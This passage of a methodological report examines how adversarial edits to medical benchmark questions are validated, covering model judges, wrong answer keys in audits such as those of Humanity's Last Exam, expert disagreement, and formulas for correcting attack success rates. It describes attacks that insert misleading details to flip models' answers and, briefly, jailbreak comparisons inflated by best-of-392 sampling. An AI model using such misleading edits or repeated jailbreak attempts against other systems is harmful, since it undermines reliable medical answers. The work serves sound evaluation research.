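A judge that approved every item would also score 94% if the experts had objected to 6% of them. The experts agreed with each other on 89.2% of items. If that figure describes pairs of experts making the same yes/no judgment, one expert objected and the other did not on 10.8% of items, so experts objected to at least 5.4% of items on average. That is far more than the 0.2% the model objected to.

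The reported kappa between experts makes the figures even harder to reconcile. A kappa of 0.714 with 89.2% agreement implies that each expert objected to about a quarter of the items, so a judge that almost never objected would have agreed with them on only about 75% of the items. The experts' sample may have contained many more damaged questions than the model's, although the paper describes both as samples of the same kinds of edit.

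The difference matters because the measured effects are small. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points from typos and 4.6 from deleted common words. If 5% of the edited questions were no longer answerable, those questions could account for much of either loss.

GPT-4o's ratings of paraphrases, on a scale from 1 to 5, agreed with human ratings with a weighted kappa of 0.678. About 98% of the human ratings were 4 or 5, so Romanou and colleagues mixed in some deliberately bad paraphrases. If the kappa includes those, it partly reflects how easy they were to spot. The raters were also AI experts grading the quality of paraphrases, which is a different task from deciding whether a medical answer is still correct.

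A model's judgment of whether an edit is valid also depends on the question it is asked. In *perturber*, a software tool that makes small edits to text, Tran (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B decide whether pairs of texts had the same meaning. On average, it accepted 67% of edits meant to preserve meaning and 15% of edits that changed the content. But it also accepted a pair in which "What is the capital of France" had become a question starting "Why did the capital of France". It often rejected edits that only added a persona or an emotional plea, although these leave the answer unchanged. Tran used only six source texts, so the percentages are rough.

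None of these figures measures how well a model judge agrees with clinicians about edited medical questions. The closest evidence comes from MedMisBench, where a model had already screened the questions, but the clinical panel still did not clearly endorse the answer key for about one item in six.

### When one model family writes, filters and sits the test

Models from the same developer often learn from similar data and may share gaps in their knowledge. If models from one family write the edits, judge whether they are valid and are then tested on them, those shared gaps can raise their scores.

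Suppose the writer and judge models come from a family that doesn't account for nitrofurantoin working poorly in advanced kidney disease. The writer model adds the disease to a question as an irrelevant detail, and the judge model approves it. The test then marks a target model from the same family correct for keeping nitrofurantoin, and marks a model from another family wrong for correctly switching to ceftriaxone.

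Now suppose that models in the family wrongly choose fluconazole as the best treatment when the question mentions a sister's yeast infection. The judge rejects this edit for appearing to change the answer. The edit is valid and would have fooled the target, but the target is never tested on it.

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two judges each miss 20% of invalid edits independently, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same edits, 20% still do.

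The model that does the judging often has another role in the same study. In *Brittlebench*, GPT-5 judged edits and was also tested, while GPT-4o both wrote and rated the paraphrases. In Golsefid's study, GPT-4o-mini graded models, including itself, on how well they recognised unanswerable questions. In the attacks by Pan and colleagues, the model that wrote combined edits also checked them.

The published results don't show a clear advantage for models from the judge's own family. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points on GPT-4o's paraphrases, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4. GPT-4o-mini gave itself a slightly higher score than it gave two stronger models, but it gave the small model phi4-mini an even higher score. However, neither study repeated the judging with a model from another family, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed.

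A model can still be the better check when the task requires facts the reviewer doesn't know. In the RABBITS project, researchers used GPT-4o to check whether each of 4,297 brand names had the same main ingredient as its generic drug and was mainly for humans. They removed 1,247 names (29%) as a result. Few physicians would know thousands of obscure brands, including veterinary ones. GPT-4o was also evaluated on the finished test, which makes the check partly circular, but this is less worrying here because anyone can look up what a brand contains, and physicians read the resulting questions.

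A strong model may also detect a detail that doctors miss, as DeepSeek-R1 did on some of the trap questions by Kim and colleagues. A model judge's objection is therefore often more useful than its approval. A doctor can check in a minute an objection that nitrofurantoin works poorly in advanced kidney disease, but after an approval the doctor still has to look for problems the model might have missed.

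## What if experts disagree or the original answer key is wrong?

An attack success rate is only as reliable as the answer key used to calculate it, and the key can be wrong before anyone edits the question. Audits of unedited benchmarks have found faults in about 7% to well over 25% of questions. The auditors are also experts, and they often disagree with each other.

### Audits of unedited questions

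MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reports a manual re-check of 100 questions per subject, a set now called MMLU-Redux, and estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. The error rate varies widely between subjects, and in virology 57% of the checked questions had an error.

MedQA has a similar overall rate of flawed questions. Saab, Tu and colleagues at Google (2024), in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, asked physicians to re-examine its test questions and judged 7.4% unfit for use. Those questions lacked key information, had a wrong answer marked as correct or allowed more than one reasonable reading. The sickle cell question that MedFuzz attacked lacks key information because its test result was in a picture that is missing.

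The most disputed keys belong to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), whose 2,500 public questions come from nearly 1,000 contributors. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI accepted a question for review only if leading models failed it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which went to reviewers with graduate degrees. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

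Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share of wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. If models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 sound questions remain. A model that gives the true answer to a wrongly keyed question is marked as failing it, so nearly all 50 of those remain too. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%. MedFuzz raises the share of faulty edits in the same way.

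*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions by FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. FutureHouse ran its own agent on 321 questions and had independent specialists examine the results. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of HLE's answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

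One disputed question asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert both read the US pharmacy standard as applying the one-hour limit to vials and requiring ampules to be used immediately. Another question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key gives oganesson. Laboratories have made only about five atoms of oganesson, and chemists expect it to be a solid. The ampule answer appears to be wrong, but whether the oganesson answer is correct depends on what counts as a gas and as part of the Earth.

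HLE's makers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of them, or 25% if one expert's disagreement was enough to flag a question.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later audited the whole benchmark. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several models also attempted every question eight times each, to show where their answers differed from the key. Experts at Alibaba, where the researchers work, then made the final decisions. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged. Another 1,143 had faults that could be fixed without changing what the question tested. Two expert teams independently proposed repairs for these before a final ruling. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

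Not all 1,832 keys were necessarily wrong, since a question could also need repair because its wording was ambiguous or information was missing. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average over the whole benchmark, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If both scores cover the same set and nearly all of the gain came from those questions, they make up roughly a quarter of the set.

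The gain may be somewhat inflated. The audit used disagreement between models and the answer key as a warning sign, so it was more likely to catch wrong keys that differed from the models' answers than wrong keys that matched them. Correcting only the first kind raises models' scores.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, replaced HLE in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version from HLE's original makers. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the questions take open answers, which another model compares with the answer key. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 64%.

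Correcting the answer keys matters much more now than when HLE appeared. The model o1 scored 8% on the original, so even if 18% of the keys were wrong, correcting them would probably have added only a point or two. A model that answers 78% of the questions correctly would score about 64% on a benchmark with that many wrong keys, a loss of 14 points.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78% on the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond and 58% on the knowledge half. Artificial Analysis takes this to mean that the knowledge questions are harder, which is likely. But a higher rate of wrong answers in the key for the knowledge questions would also produce a gap like this, and Artificial Analysis gives no error rate for either half.

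### When a correction counts as a failure

A wrong answer key distorts an ordinary benchmark score because correct answers are marked wrong. It can also distort the results of an attack. Attacks target only questions where the model's original answer matched the key, so if the key is wrong, the original answer was wrong too. Any edit that changes that answer can then count as a successful attack, even if the new answer is correct.

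Suppose a model first answers that an opened ampule is good for an hour. The attacker adds that the pharmacist cannot reseal the glass, and the model changes its answer to "use it immediately". If FutureHouse is right about the standard, the edit corrected the model's answer, but it still counts as a successful attack in the attack success rate.

Questions with wrong answer keys can make up a larger share of an attack's successes than of the questions attacked. In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 questions, 70 have wrong keys. The model matches the key on 850 of the sound questions and 20 of the wrongly keyed ones. An attack then changes its answer on 100 of the 850 and 15 of the 20. The rate is higher among the wrongly keyed questions because a model is often less sure of an answer that isn't true. The attack success rate is 115/870, or 13.2%. Wrongly keyed questions are about 2% of the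 870 attacked but account for 15 of the 115 successes, or 13%.

Comparing the question before and after the edit won't reveal a wrong answer key. A reviewer asked whether the edit changed the correct answer can truthfully say no, even though the key is wrong for both versions. Someone also has to check the original question and its answer key.

### Why experts disagree

Much of what researchers know about models in medicine depends on the judgments of small groups of raters. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged models' answers. Panels usually had five members or fewer, and the most common raters were clinicians from a single specialty. Most studies used five-point scales or scoring rules that the researchers wrote themselves. The studies' reported limitations included subjective raters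 and a lack of standard criteria.

The review describes how researchers set up the judging. Despite its title, it does not measure how consistently the raters judged, and it mostly uses "reliability" to mean whether people can trust a model's answers. Yang and colleagues also did not assess the quality of the studies. They found that "accuracy" covered agreement with clinical guidelines, factual correctness and the quality of the sources, and that five studies did not define their criteria. Under such conditions, two careful doctors could easily give the same answer different marks.

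Experts sometimes disagree because one of them overlooked a detail. If an edit to the bladder infection item adds advanced kidney disease and one of three doctors still chooses nitrofurantoin, that doctor has probably missed the edit. Pointing it out should be enough to change their answer. This kind of disagreement reflects a lapse in attention, so it isn't evidence about which answer is correct.

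In the case with the dull backache and no recorded temperature, the doctors may agree about everything medical. They might all think nitrofurantoin has about a 70% chance of being right, but one calls that a clear best answer and another calls it ambiguous. They differ in how much doubt they will tolerate, which shows when one rater is stricter on question after question. The two clinicians who reviewed Xu and colleagues' edits had a kappa of only 0.25, and they differed almost entirely in this way.

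Suppose the edit gives the woman a creatinine clearance of 45 mL/min (a measure of how well the kidneys filter). The US prescribing information rules out nitrofurantoin below 60, but the American Geriatrics Society's advice for older patients allows short courses down to 30. Two doctors can read every word, apply the same standard of proof and still disagree, each with a respectable source. More discussion might not resolve the disagreement, because the evidence doesn't settle which threshold is right.

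The HLE audits show how much the result can depend on the rule for flagging a question, although they did not all cover the same questions.

| Audit | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HLE's makers | Experts disagreed with the key | 18% |
| HLE's makers | At least one expert disagreed | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Published research contradicted the key | About 29% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Experts did not accept it exactly as it stood | 73% |

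### Alternatives to a single key

Majority voting works well against careless mistakes. If three doctors are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 97% of the time. But doctors learn from the same textbooks, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of them share. Voting also discards how much the doctors disagreed. In Gourabathina and colleagues' triage study, the answer key treated a two-to-one split among physicians the same as a unanimous vote.

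In adjudication, the experts judge separately and someone then compares their reasons. Zhai and colleagues used it for their repairs. Unlike a vote, it can let one doctor who noticed the kidney disease overrule two who didn't. But the adjudicator's own opinion, or a model's answer shown alongside the experts' answers, may replace the panel's judgment.

A benchmark can also accept several answers. Li and colleagues did this for real messages from patients, which often leave out too much information to support a single correct diagnosis. For each message, they recorded which diagnoses were plausible, which were highly likely and which were too dangerous to miss. They then scored a model's list of diagnoses separately on how many were plausible and on how many of the likely and dangerous conditions it included.

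Those scores can move in opposite directions. When Li and colleagues had the messages rewritten in neutral medical language, the models' suggestions became more plausible, but their lists left out more of the likely and dangerous conditions. If the answer key had listed only one diagnosis, the same edit could have looked like an improvement or an attack, depending on which diagnosis it was. When a question has several acceptable answers, an attack that only moves the model from one of them to another should not count as a success.

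Deciding which answers belong in the set is difficult. If it includes too many, a model can be misled and still give an answer that counts as acceptable. Li and colleagues used several leading models instead of doctors to draw up the sets, and compared the models' judgments with clinicians' on samples. This makes the method affordable, but the sets will omit any diagnosis that none of the models produces.

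Medical schools have a more graded method, the script concordance test. It gives a short case and a plan or diagnosis under consideration, then adds a new finding and asks how the finding changes things, on a scale from −2 to +2. A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions. In the usual scoring, the most popular answer on the panel earns one point and every other answer earns part of a point:

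credit = (panel members who chose the answer) / (panel members who chose the most popular answer)

For example, a woman has a simple bladder infection, and her doctor plans to treat it with nitrofurantoin. The new finding is a creatinine clearance of 45. A hypothetical panel of 15 doctors might answer as follows.

| Effect on the plan | Doctors | Share of panel | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2: much less appropriate | 3 | 20% | 3/8 = 0.375 |
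| −1: somewhat less appropriate | 8 | 53% | 8/8 = 1 |
| 0: no change | 4 | 27% | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| +1 or +2: more appropriate | 0 | 0% | 0 |

If a model answers −1 to the original prompt and 0 to a reworded one, its credit falls from 1 to 0.5. With a single answer key, the same change would count as a complete failure.

This format suits attacks unusually well because each question already makes an edit by adding a new detail, and the panel judges how much that detail should matter. If the detail were the sister's yeast infection, nearly all 15 doctors should choose 0. A spread of answers would suggest that the edit is less harmless than its author thought.

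Still, partial credit counts every vote as a reasonable opinion. If the three doctors who chose −2 had misread 45 as 15, test-takers who chose −2 would still get 0.375 of a point. Someone who always answers 0 would also get half a point here without knowing anything. And if most of the panel makes the same mistake, the wrong answer gets full credit, as it would under a majority vote. Gourabathina and colleagues took 148 of their cases from script concordance tests but replaced the graded scale with yes/no decisions and a majority of three, so their scores lost the information about expert disagreement that the format was designed to keep.

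### When the model may be better than the panel

In that triage study, GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the physicians on the unedited cases, even though the physicians had the advantage that their own votes set the answer key. GPT-4o had a smaller advantage, because its answer was the majority of three runs.

This is evidence that an old model could predict what a group of doctors would recommend about as well as one of those doctors could, but it doesn't show which recommendations were better for patients. Gourabathina and colleagues also found that most models recommended more unnecessary care than physicians did. They counted care as unnecessary if most of the physicians had advised against it, and nobody followed the patients to see whether the extra tests would have found anything.

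An answer key made from experts' majority votes cannot show that a model is more accurate than the majority. Suppose the majority is right on 95% of yes/no decisions and a model is right on 99%, with independent errors. The model would agree with the key on only 94.1% of decisions, while a model that always gave the majority's answer, including its mistakes, would score 100%.

The consequences are worse for attacks, where the cases of interest are those in which the model changes its answer and the experts don't. As a hypothetical example, suppose a panel approves 1,000 edits as preserving the correct answer, but 50 of them actually change it.

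| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Misled by the 950 valid edits | 30%, or 285 | 2%, or 19 |
| Rightly changes its answer on the other 50 | 20%, or 10 | 80%, or 40 |
| Changes that were justified | 10 of 295 (3%) | 40 of 59 (68%) |

The panel and the edits are the same in both columns. Nearly every change of answer by the weaker model is a real mistake, so the panel's errors hardly matter, but most of the stronger model's apparent failures are actually errors by the panel. An approval rate that was good enough for testing GPT-3.5 in 2024 may therefore not be good enough for a current model.

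No published study has yet shown that this relation holds between clinical panels and current models on edited questions, but there are hints that it might on some. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine trap questions that most of the physicians in Kim and colleagues' study got wrong, and the models that Zhai and colleagues tested did far better on faulty HLE questions once experts had corrected them.

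### Should votes or evidence decide?

One response is that expert judgment has to remain the standard despite its faults. The patients in exam questions don't exist, so they have no outcomes to check. Even real outcomes are noisy, since a woman may recover on a poorly chosen antibiotic or become ill on the right one. Many questions also ask for the "most appropriate" step, which involves weighing cost, risk and a patient's wishes. No trial can settle that alone, because "most appropriate" partly means what professionals agree on.

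But doctors have sometimes agreed on an answer that was badly wrong. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, until a large trial called CAST found that two of those drugs increased deaths. A panel of doctors in 1985 might well have marked a model wrong for advising against them. On this view, an answer key should be based on trials, test results or what later happened to patients, and on experts' votes only when those are missing.

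The dispute over HLE's chemistry and biology answers was partly between these positions. FutureHouse compared the answers with published research, while the benchmark's makers asked more experts. FutureHouse's method lets anyone look up the pharmacy standard and check the reading, but it left a fifth of the questions open to interpretation and still needed specialists to explain what the literature meant.

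Evidence should therefore count for more than expert votes in deciding whether a model made a mistake. If ten doctors approve an answer key but a guideline or trial clearly contradicts it, the key is wrong, and graders should not penalize a model for departing from it. When the evidence doesn't settle the answer, as with a creatinine clearance of 45, disagreement among the experts is a reason to accept both answers or drop the question.

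Whether an attack would fool an expert is a question about people, so trial results can't replace experts' answers. Those answers can show that competent doctors, given the same text, would keep their original answer. This is useful to a hospital deciding whether a model adds a kind of error that its staff would not make, even if the staff are sometimes wrong. But the experts' answers don't show that the original answer was right, and the stronger the model, the more often that will be in doubt.

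## How should experts review attacks, and how should scores be corrected?

Many researchers who test medical models involve experts, but it is often unclear whether those experts checked the answer key after the edit. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how medical language models handle altered or misleading input. It reports expert involvement in 19 of them (58%), and its table of the individual studies shows what the experts did.

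| Experts and their role | Studies |
|---|---|
| From the right field, helped with the design only | 10 |
| From the right field, helped with the design and assessed results | 8 |
| From the right field, assessed results only | 1 |
| From another field, only partly matched, or still students | 5 |
| No experts recorded | 9 |

The 58% covers only the first three rows. The fourth row includes MedPerturb, whose readers were medical students, and a study in which a specialist in obstetrics and gynaecology assessed answers from across medicine.

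"Design" can mean planning the study or writing the prompts, and "assessment" usually means judging what the models wrote. Chang and colleagues had no category for checking that the original answer was still correct. They also missed some checks of this kind. For example, they list MedFuzz as having no expert involvement, although physicians among its co-authors read ten of its edits.

They also asked whether a clinician could plausibly pose each study's questions in routine work. Of the 33 studies, 11 clearly passed, three were mixed and 19 failed. Fifteen of the 19 failed because their questions were meant to deceive, for example by asking a model to explain why a wrong option is correct. Studies with experts from the right field passed more often (8 of 19, against 3 of the other 14), but with so few studies the difference could be due to chance.

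These ratings concern realism, not whether the original answer was still correct.

### Why a search for failures collects invalid items

The film review experiments suggested that successful edits are more likely to be invalid than failed ones. How much more likely depends on the model.

Suppose researchers edit 1,000 questions that a model first answered correctly, and 150 of the edits are invalid. The model's new answers differ from the original answer key on 80% of the invalid items and 20% of the valid ones, which gives 120 + 170 = 290 apparent failures. Invalid items make up 15% of the test but 41% of the apparent failures. If a better model failed on only 2% of the valid items but still differed from the key on 120 of the invalid ones, it would have 137 apparent failures, 88% of them on invalid items.

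In general, let q be the share of edits that are invalid, u the share of invalid items on which the model leaves the key, and v the share of valid items on which it does. Then

invalid share of failures = qu / (qu + (1 − q)v).

The same relation is simpler as odds:

odds that a failure is invalid = q/(1 − q) × u/v.

This is Bayes' rule, as in the sickle cell calculation. The starting odds that an item is invalid are 150 to 850, or 3 to 17. The first model is four times as likely to depart from the answer key on an invalid item as on a valid one, so the odds are 12 to 17 among the items where it departs from the key. For the better model the ratio is 40, so the odds are 120 to 17. The invalid share of these items therefore rises as models improve, even if the edits stay the same.

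Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect with photographs from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition whose labels people have since rechecked. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong, but the figure was 61% among images on which all 66 classifiers were marked wrong. Each time a stricter rule halved the number of remaining images, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. Researchers who keep only the attacks that fool several models, in the hope of finding a general weakness, therefore risk collecting invalid items, because every good model will be marked wrong on those.

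Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been scored as wrong. The question or its reference answer was at fault in 86 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in four, and the model was wrong in the other eight. Across six benchmarks, the model was at fault in 19 of 308 cases. These were ordinary questions rather than attacks, but the researchers selected most of them as attacks are selected, by looking for failures.

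The physicists checked the question first and gave each case only one label. Some of the 86 may therefore also contain a mistake by the model, so the model may have made more than eight errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that the share of models' errors caused by faulty questions ranged from 0% to 93%, depending on the benchmark.

Human review can reduce the number of disputed answers in an adversarial question set. Guo expected AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote about pictures to fool models, to contain more disputed answers than an ordinary set of questions about pictures. It contained fewer, 10.5% compared with 19.2% in the ordinary set. After seeing this result, Guo attributed it to the fact that questions annotators judged invalid had been removed from AdVQA.

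### What repeated attempts add

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues use this formula in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) to criticise comparisons of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. In one published comparison, a method scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the first figure came from the best of 392 responses per request and the second from a single response.

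They also sent one model a set of harmful requests 50 times each, without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader. An attack that gets five tries should therefore be compared with the same model answering the unedited question five times.

Repeated attempts also produce more invalid items. In the example with 1,000 edits, the first model fails on 29% of questions after one try. With five independent tries, the attack success rate would be 82%. For the better model, which fails on only 2% of valid edits, the rate would rise from 13.7% to 52%, and 88% of those successes would still be invalid.

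The invalid share stays constant in this calculation because we assumed that every question is equally easy to attack. In practice, a model is harder to fool on some questions than on others. Suppose that valid edits never fool the first model on half of the questions and fool it 40% of the time on the rest. The average is still 20%, and after one try 41% of the failures are invalid, as before. That share rises to 51% after five tries and approaches 63% with unlimited tries. It rises because valid edits soon succeed on the easier questions, so later successes come increasingly from questions where only an invalid edit can work.

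An attacker that learns from its failures could make this worse. After several harmless details have failed, it may try adding real evidence for a distractor. Nobody appears to have measured this for MedFuzz, but it would be easy. Researchers would record the round in which each successful edit appeared, and reviewers would judge the edits without knowing the round.

### Correcting a reported rate

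The reported attack success rate A mixes valid and invalid items:

A = qu + (1 − q)v, so v = (A − qu) / (1 − q).

The corrected rate, v, is how often the model departs from the answer key on valid items. Researchers know A, the rate on all items, and can estimate q, the share of items that are invalid, by reviewing a sample. If they don't know u, the rate on invalid items, they can still find the limits of v. The lowest possible v is (A − q)/(1 − q), when the model departs from the key on every invalid item (u = 1). The highest is A/(1 − q), when it departs from the key on none of them (u = 0).

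The MedMisBench results can serve as an illustration. The average attack success rate was 51.5%, and the panel did not clearly endorse the key in 14 of 89 items, or 15.7%. The lower limit is (0.515 − 0.157)/0.843, or 42%, and the upper limit is 0.515/0.843, or 61%. These limits depend on several assumptions:

- The invalid rate among the 89 items is the same as in the whole benchmark, including the Chinese questions that the panel did not review.
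- It is also the same among the questions that each model first answered correctly, since only those count towards the attack success rate.
- The panel's verdicts are right, and an item without a clear endorsement is invalid.

The first assumption is uncertain even without the Chinese questions, because a sample of 89 is small. If the true invalid rate were 25%, which the sample does not rule out, the limits would widen to 35% and 69%.

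The upper half of the range is unlikely. In invalid items, the added claim really supports a distractor, which should make it more persuasive, so models should switch away from the keyed answer at least as often on these items as on valid ones. If they do, the rate on valid items is between 42% and 51.5%.

Most of the 89 items came with a wrong model response, so 15.7% may be closer to the invalid share among successful attacks than to the share among all edits. If it is the share among successful attacks, and invalid items are no more common among unsuccessful ones, the corrected rate is between 47% and 51.5%. Whichever share 15.7% represents, invalid items cannot explain most of the effect Zhou and colleagues found.

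Low rates are much more sensitive to invalid items. If the same 15.7% of items are invalid, GPT-5.4's true rate could be anywhere from 24% to 43%, compared with the reported 36.1%. Any reported rate below 15.7% could come entirely from invalid items.

Researchers can do better than limits by reviewing two samples, one of successful attacks and one of attacks after which the model kept its answer. If s is the invalid share in the first group and r the invalid share in the second, then

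corrected rate = A(1 − s) / [A(1 − s) + (1 − A)(1 − r)].

In the example with 1,000 edits, A is 29%, s is 41% and r is 30/710, or 4%. The corrected rate, the share of valid edits that fooled the model, is 170/850, or 20%.

Each model needs its own correction. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack succeeds against each of two models 50% of the time, and a grader judges 80% of each model's responses correctly. The expected scores are still 60% and 46%, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. An outdated answer key can distort comparisons in the same way.

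Invalid items may distort rankings less than rates. When Guo corrected the labels in part of the ImageNet-Hard benchmark, no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. But those models were all tested on the same items. An attacker that writes new edits for each model will search longer against the stronger ones and may collect more invalid items there. Choosing questions by one model's failures also makes comparisons with that model unfair. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) points out that a rival can then score higher just by making different errors.

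### A protocol for reviewing attacks

The review should begin with written rules, including one on whether readers should take the question's text as true. The models should get the same instruction. Reviewers should also work within their own specialties, as the physicists in the audit by Ansari and colleagues did.

Each expert should first answer the question without seeing the answer key, with "no clear best answer" as an extra choice, and give a short reason. They should then see the key and say whether it is the single best answer. Their initial answer shows whether the edit would fool an expert, and their judgment of the key shows whether the item is valid. If a doctor picks fluconazole for the bladder infection but immediately accepts nitrofurantoin on seeing the key, the edit was misleading but valid. If the doctor picks ceftriaxone and still defends it after seeing the key, the edit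 has probably changed the correct answer.

**Reviewers should not know which version they are reading, which model was tested or what the result was.** Reviewers who know which sentence is new will read it with suspicion, and those who know a strong model failed may look harder for a flaw in the question. The MedMisBench panel knew which sentence was new and also rated the harm in the models' responses to the same items. No reviewer should see two versions of the same question, because recognising the question would reveal the edit.

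Experts should review unedited questions as controls, mixed in with the edited ones, to measure how many questions were faulty before the attack. If reviewers reject 12% of the unedited questions and 20% of the edited ones, the valid share has fallen from 88% to 80%. Assuming that no edit repaired a faulty question, the edits invalidated about 9% of the originally valid questions (1 − 0.80/0.88). All invalid items must be excluded from the score, but only that 9% should be attributed to the attack.

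Reviewers also need some edits that are known to change the answer, such as adding advanced kidney disease, to measure how often they miss one. These controls test the reviewers, unlike those in MedFuzz, which tested whether the wording of an edit had affected the model. If reviewers catch a share t of invalid items and wrongly reject a share w of valid ones, then

true invalid rate = (observed rate − w) / (t − w).

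Chouldechova and colleagues apply the same relation to graders' mistakes. Guo made a similar correction for an annotator who had judged 41% of a set of labels to be wrong. On test images with known answers, the annotator had caught 10 of 14 wrong labels and rejected no correct ones, so the corrected rate is 0.41/(10/14), or 57%. With only 14 known errors, the plausible range was 40% to 90%, so a review needs more planted errors than that.

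**Experts should review samples of both successful and failed attacks.** If they review only the successes, invalid items among the failures stay in the denominator and the corrected rate is too low. In the running example the error is small, giving 170/880, or 19.3%, instead of the true 20%. The error is larger for a model whose answers rarely change after edits. If the model's answer departed from the answer key on only 10% of the 150 invalid items, 135 of them would be among the failed attacks. Removing only the other 15 would give a rate of 17.3%.

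The physics audit was one-sided. Ansari and colleagues excluded the 86 flawed questions from the Humanity's Last Exam set, which reduced it from 202 questions to 116 and raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7%. The exclusions were reasonable, but the physicists did not check the 104 questions on which the model had at least one accepted answer. If the model had matched a wrong reference answer on some of those, it kept the credit.

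Researchers should report "ambiguous" as its own category, because how they treat this verdict can decide the result, as it did for Xu and colleagues. They should publish the attack success rate both with and without the ambiguous items. If the two rates differ a lot, the result depends on how much doubt a reader is willing to accept.

At least two experts should judge each item independently. When they disagree, a third should read their reasons, look up the relevant guideline or trial, and decide without knowing the model's answer. The original verdicts should stay on record, because agreement measured after a discussion is a poor measure of how clear the items were. Unanimous verdicts should also be checked occasionally. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that, in rare cases, a correction was wrong even when all five reviewers had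 agreed on it.

Some invalid items are worth repairing, for example by restoring a missing temperature, but a repaired item needs a new review. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reports that after language models revised flawed questions, a checking program found new flaws in 56% to 68% of them. These were flaws in the writing, not necessarily in the answer keys.

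A review of 400 questions might have the following composition.

| Questions | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Edits after which the model left the key | 200 | Invalid share of successful attacks |
| Edits after which the model kept its answer | 100 | Invalid share of unsuccessful attacks |
| Unedited questions | 50 | Doubts that existed before the attack |
| Edits known to change the answer | 50 | How often reviewers miss an invalid item |

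The first two rows need weighting before they are combined. In the running example, a sample with equal numbers of successes and failures would be about 23% invalid, although 15% of all edits are invalid. Multiplying each group's invalid share by its share of all edits gives the correct rate, 0.29 × 41% + 0.71 × 4% = 15%.

### How many edits to review

For a random sample of n edits with an invalid rate q, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n). The first three rows of the table use this formula with q = 15%. The last two rows apply when reviewers find no invalid edits.

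| Aim | Edits to review |
|---|---|
| Estimate the invalid rate to within 10 points | 49 |
| Estimate it to within 5 points | 196 |
| Estimate it to within 2 points | 1,225 |
| Show that it is below 5%, having found none | 59 |
| Show that it is below 1%, having found none | 299 |

The last two rows follow from the rule of three. If a share p of all edits is invalid, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest invalid rate still reasonably compatible with finding no invalid edits.

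In a sample of 197 edits, Xu and colleagues' two clinicians never agreed that an edit had clearly changed the answer. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of such changes at 3/197, or 1.5%. If the true rate were that high, a sample of 197 would still contain none about one time in twenty. For any single kind of edit, with about 50 examples in the sample, the limit is 6%. One clinician judged that three edits had changed the answer, and counting those would raise the overall limit to about 4%. These limits account only for sampling error, not for changes that both clinicians missed or the many edits they called ambiguous.

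An invalid rate of 1.5% is negligible for a weak model but can matter for a strong one. If a strong model fails on 2% of valid items and gives an answer that differs from the key on 80% of invalid ones, the invalid items would account for 38% of its apparent failures.

Reviewers can reach a given precision with fewer checks by concentrating on the groups they are least certain about. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, tested this on 33,403 labels of wild animals and livestock in Kenya. To estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points, random sampling took 1,481 checks by an approximate formula that needed the true variance, and 4,154 by a method with a strict guarantee. Their method, which also has a strict guarantee, typically took 603. After each check, it updates its estimate of where the errors are, directs the expert to large groups with uncertain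 labels, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. For attacks, reviewers could group items by kind of edit, though this would save fewer checks if all kinds had similar error rates.

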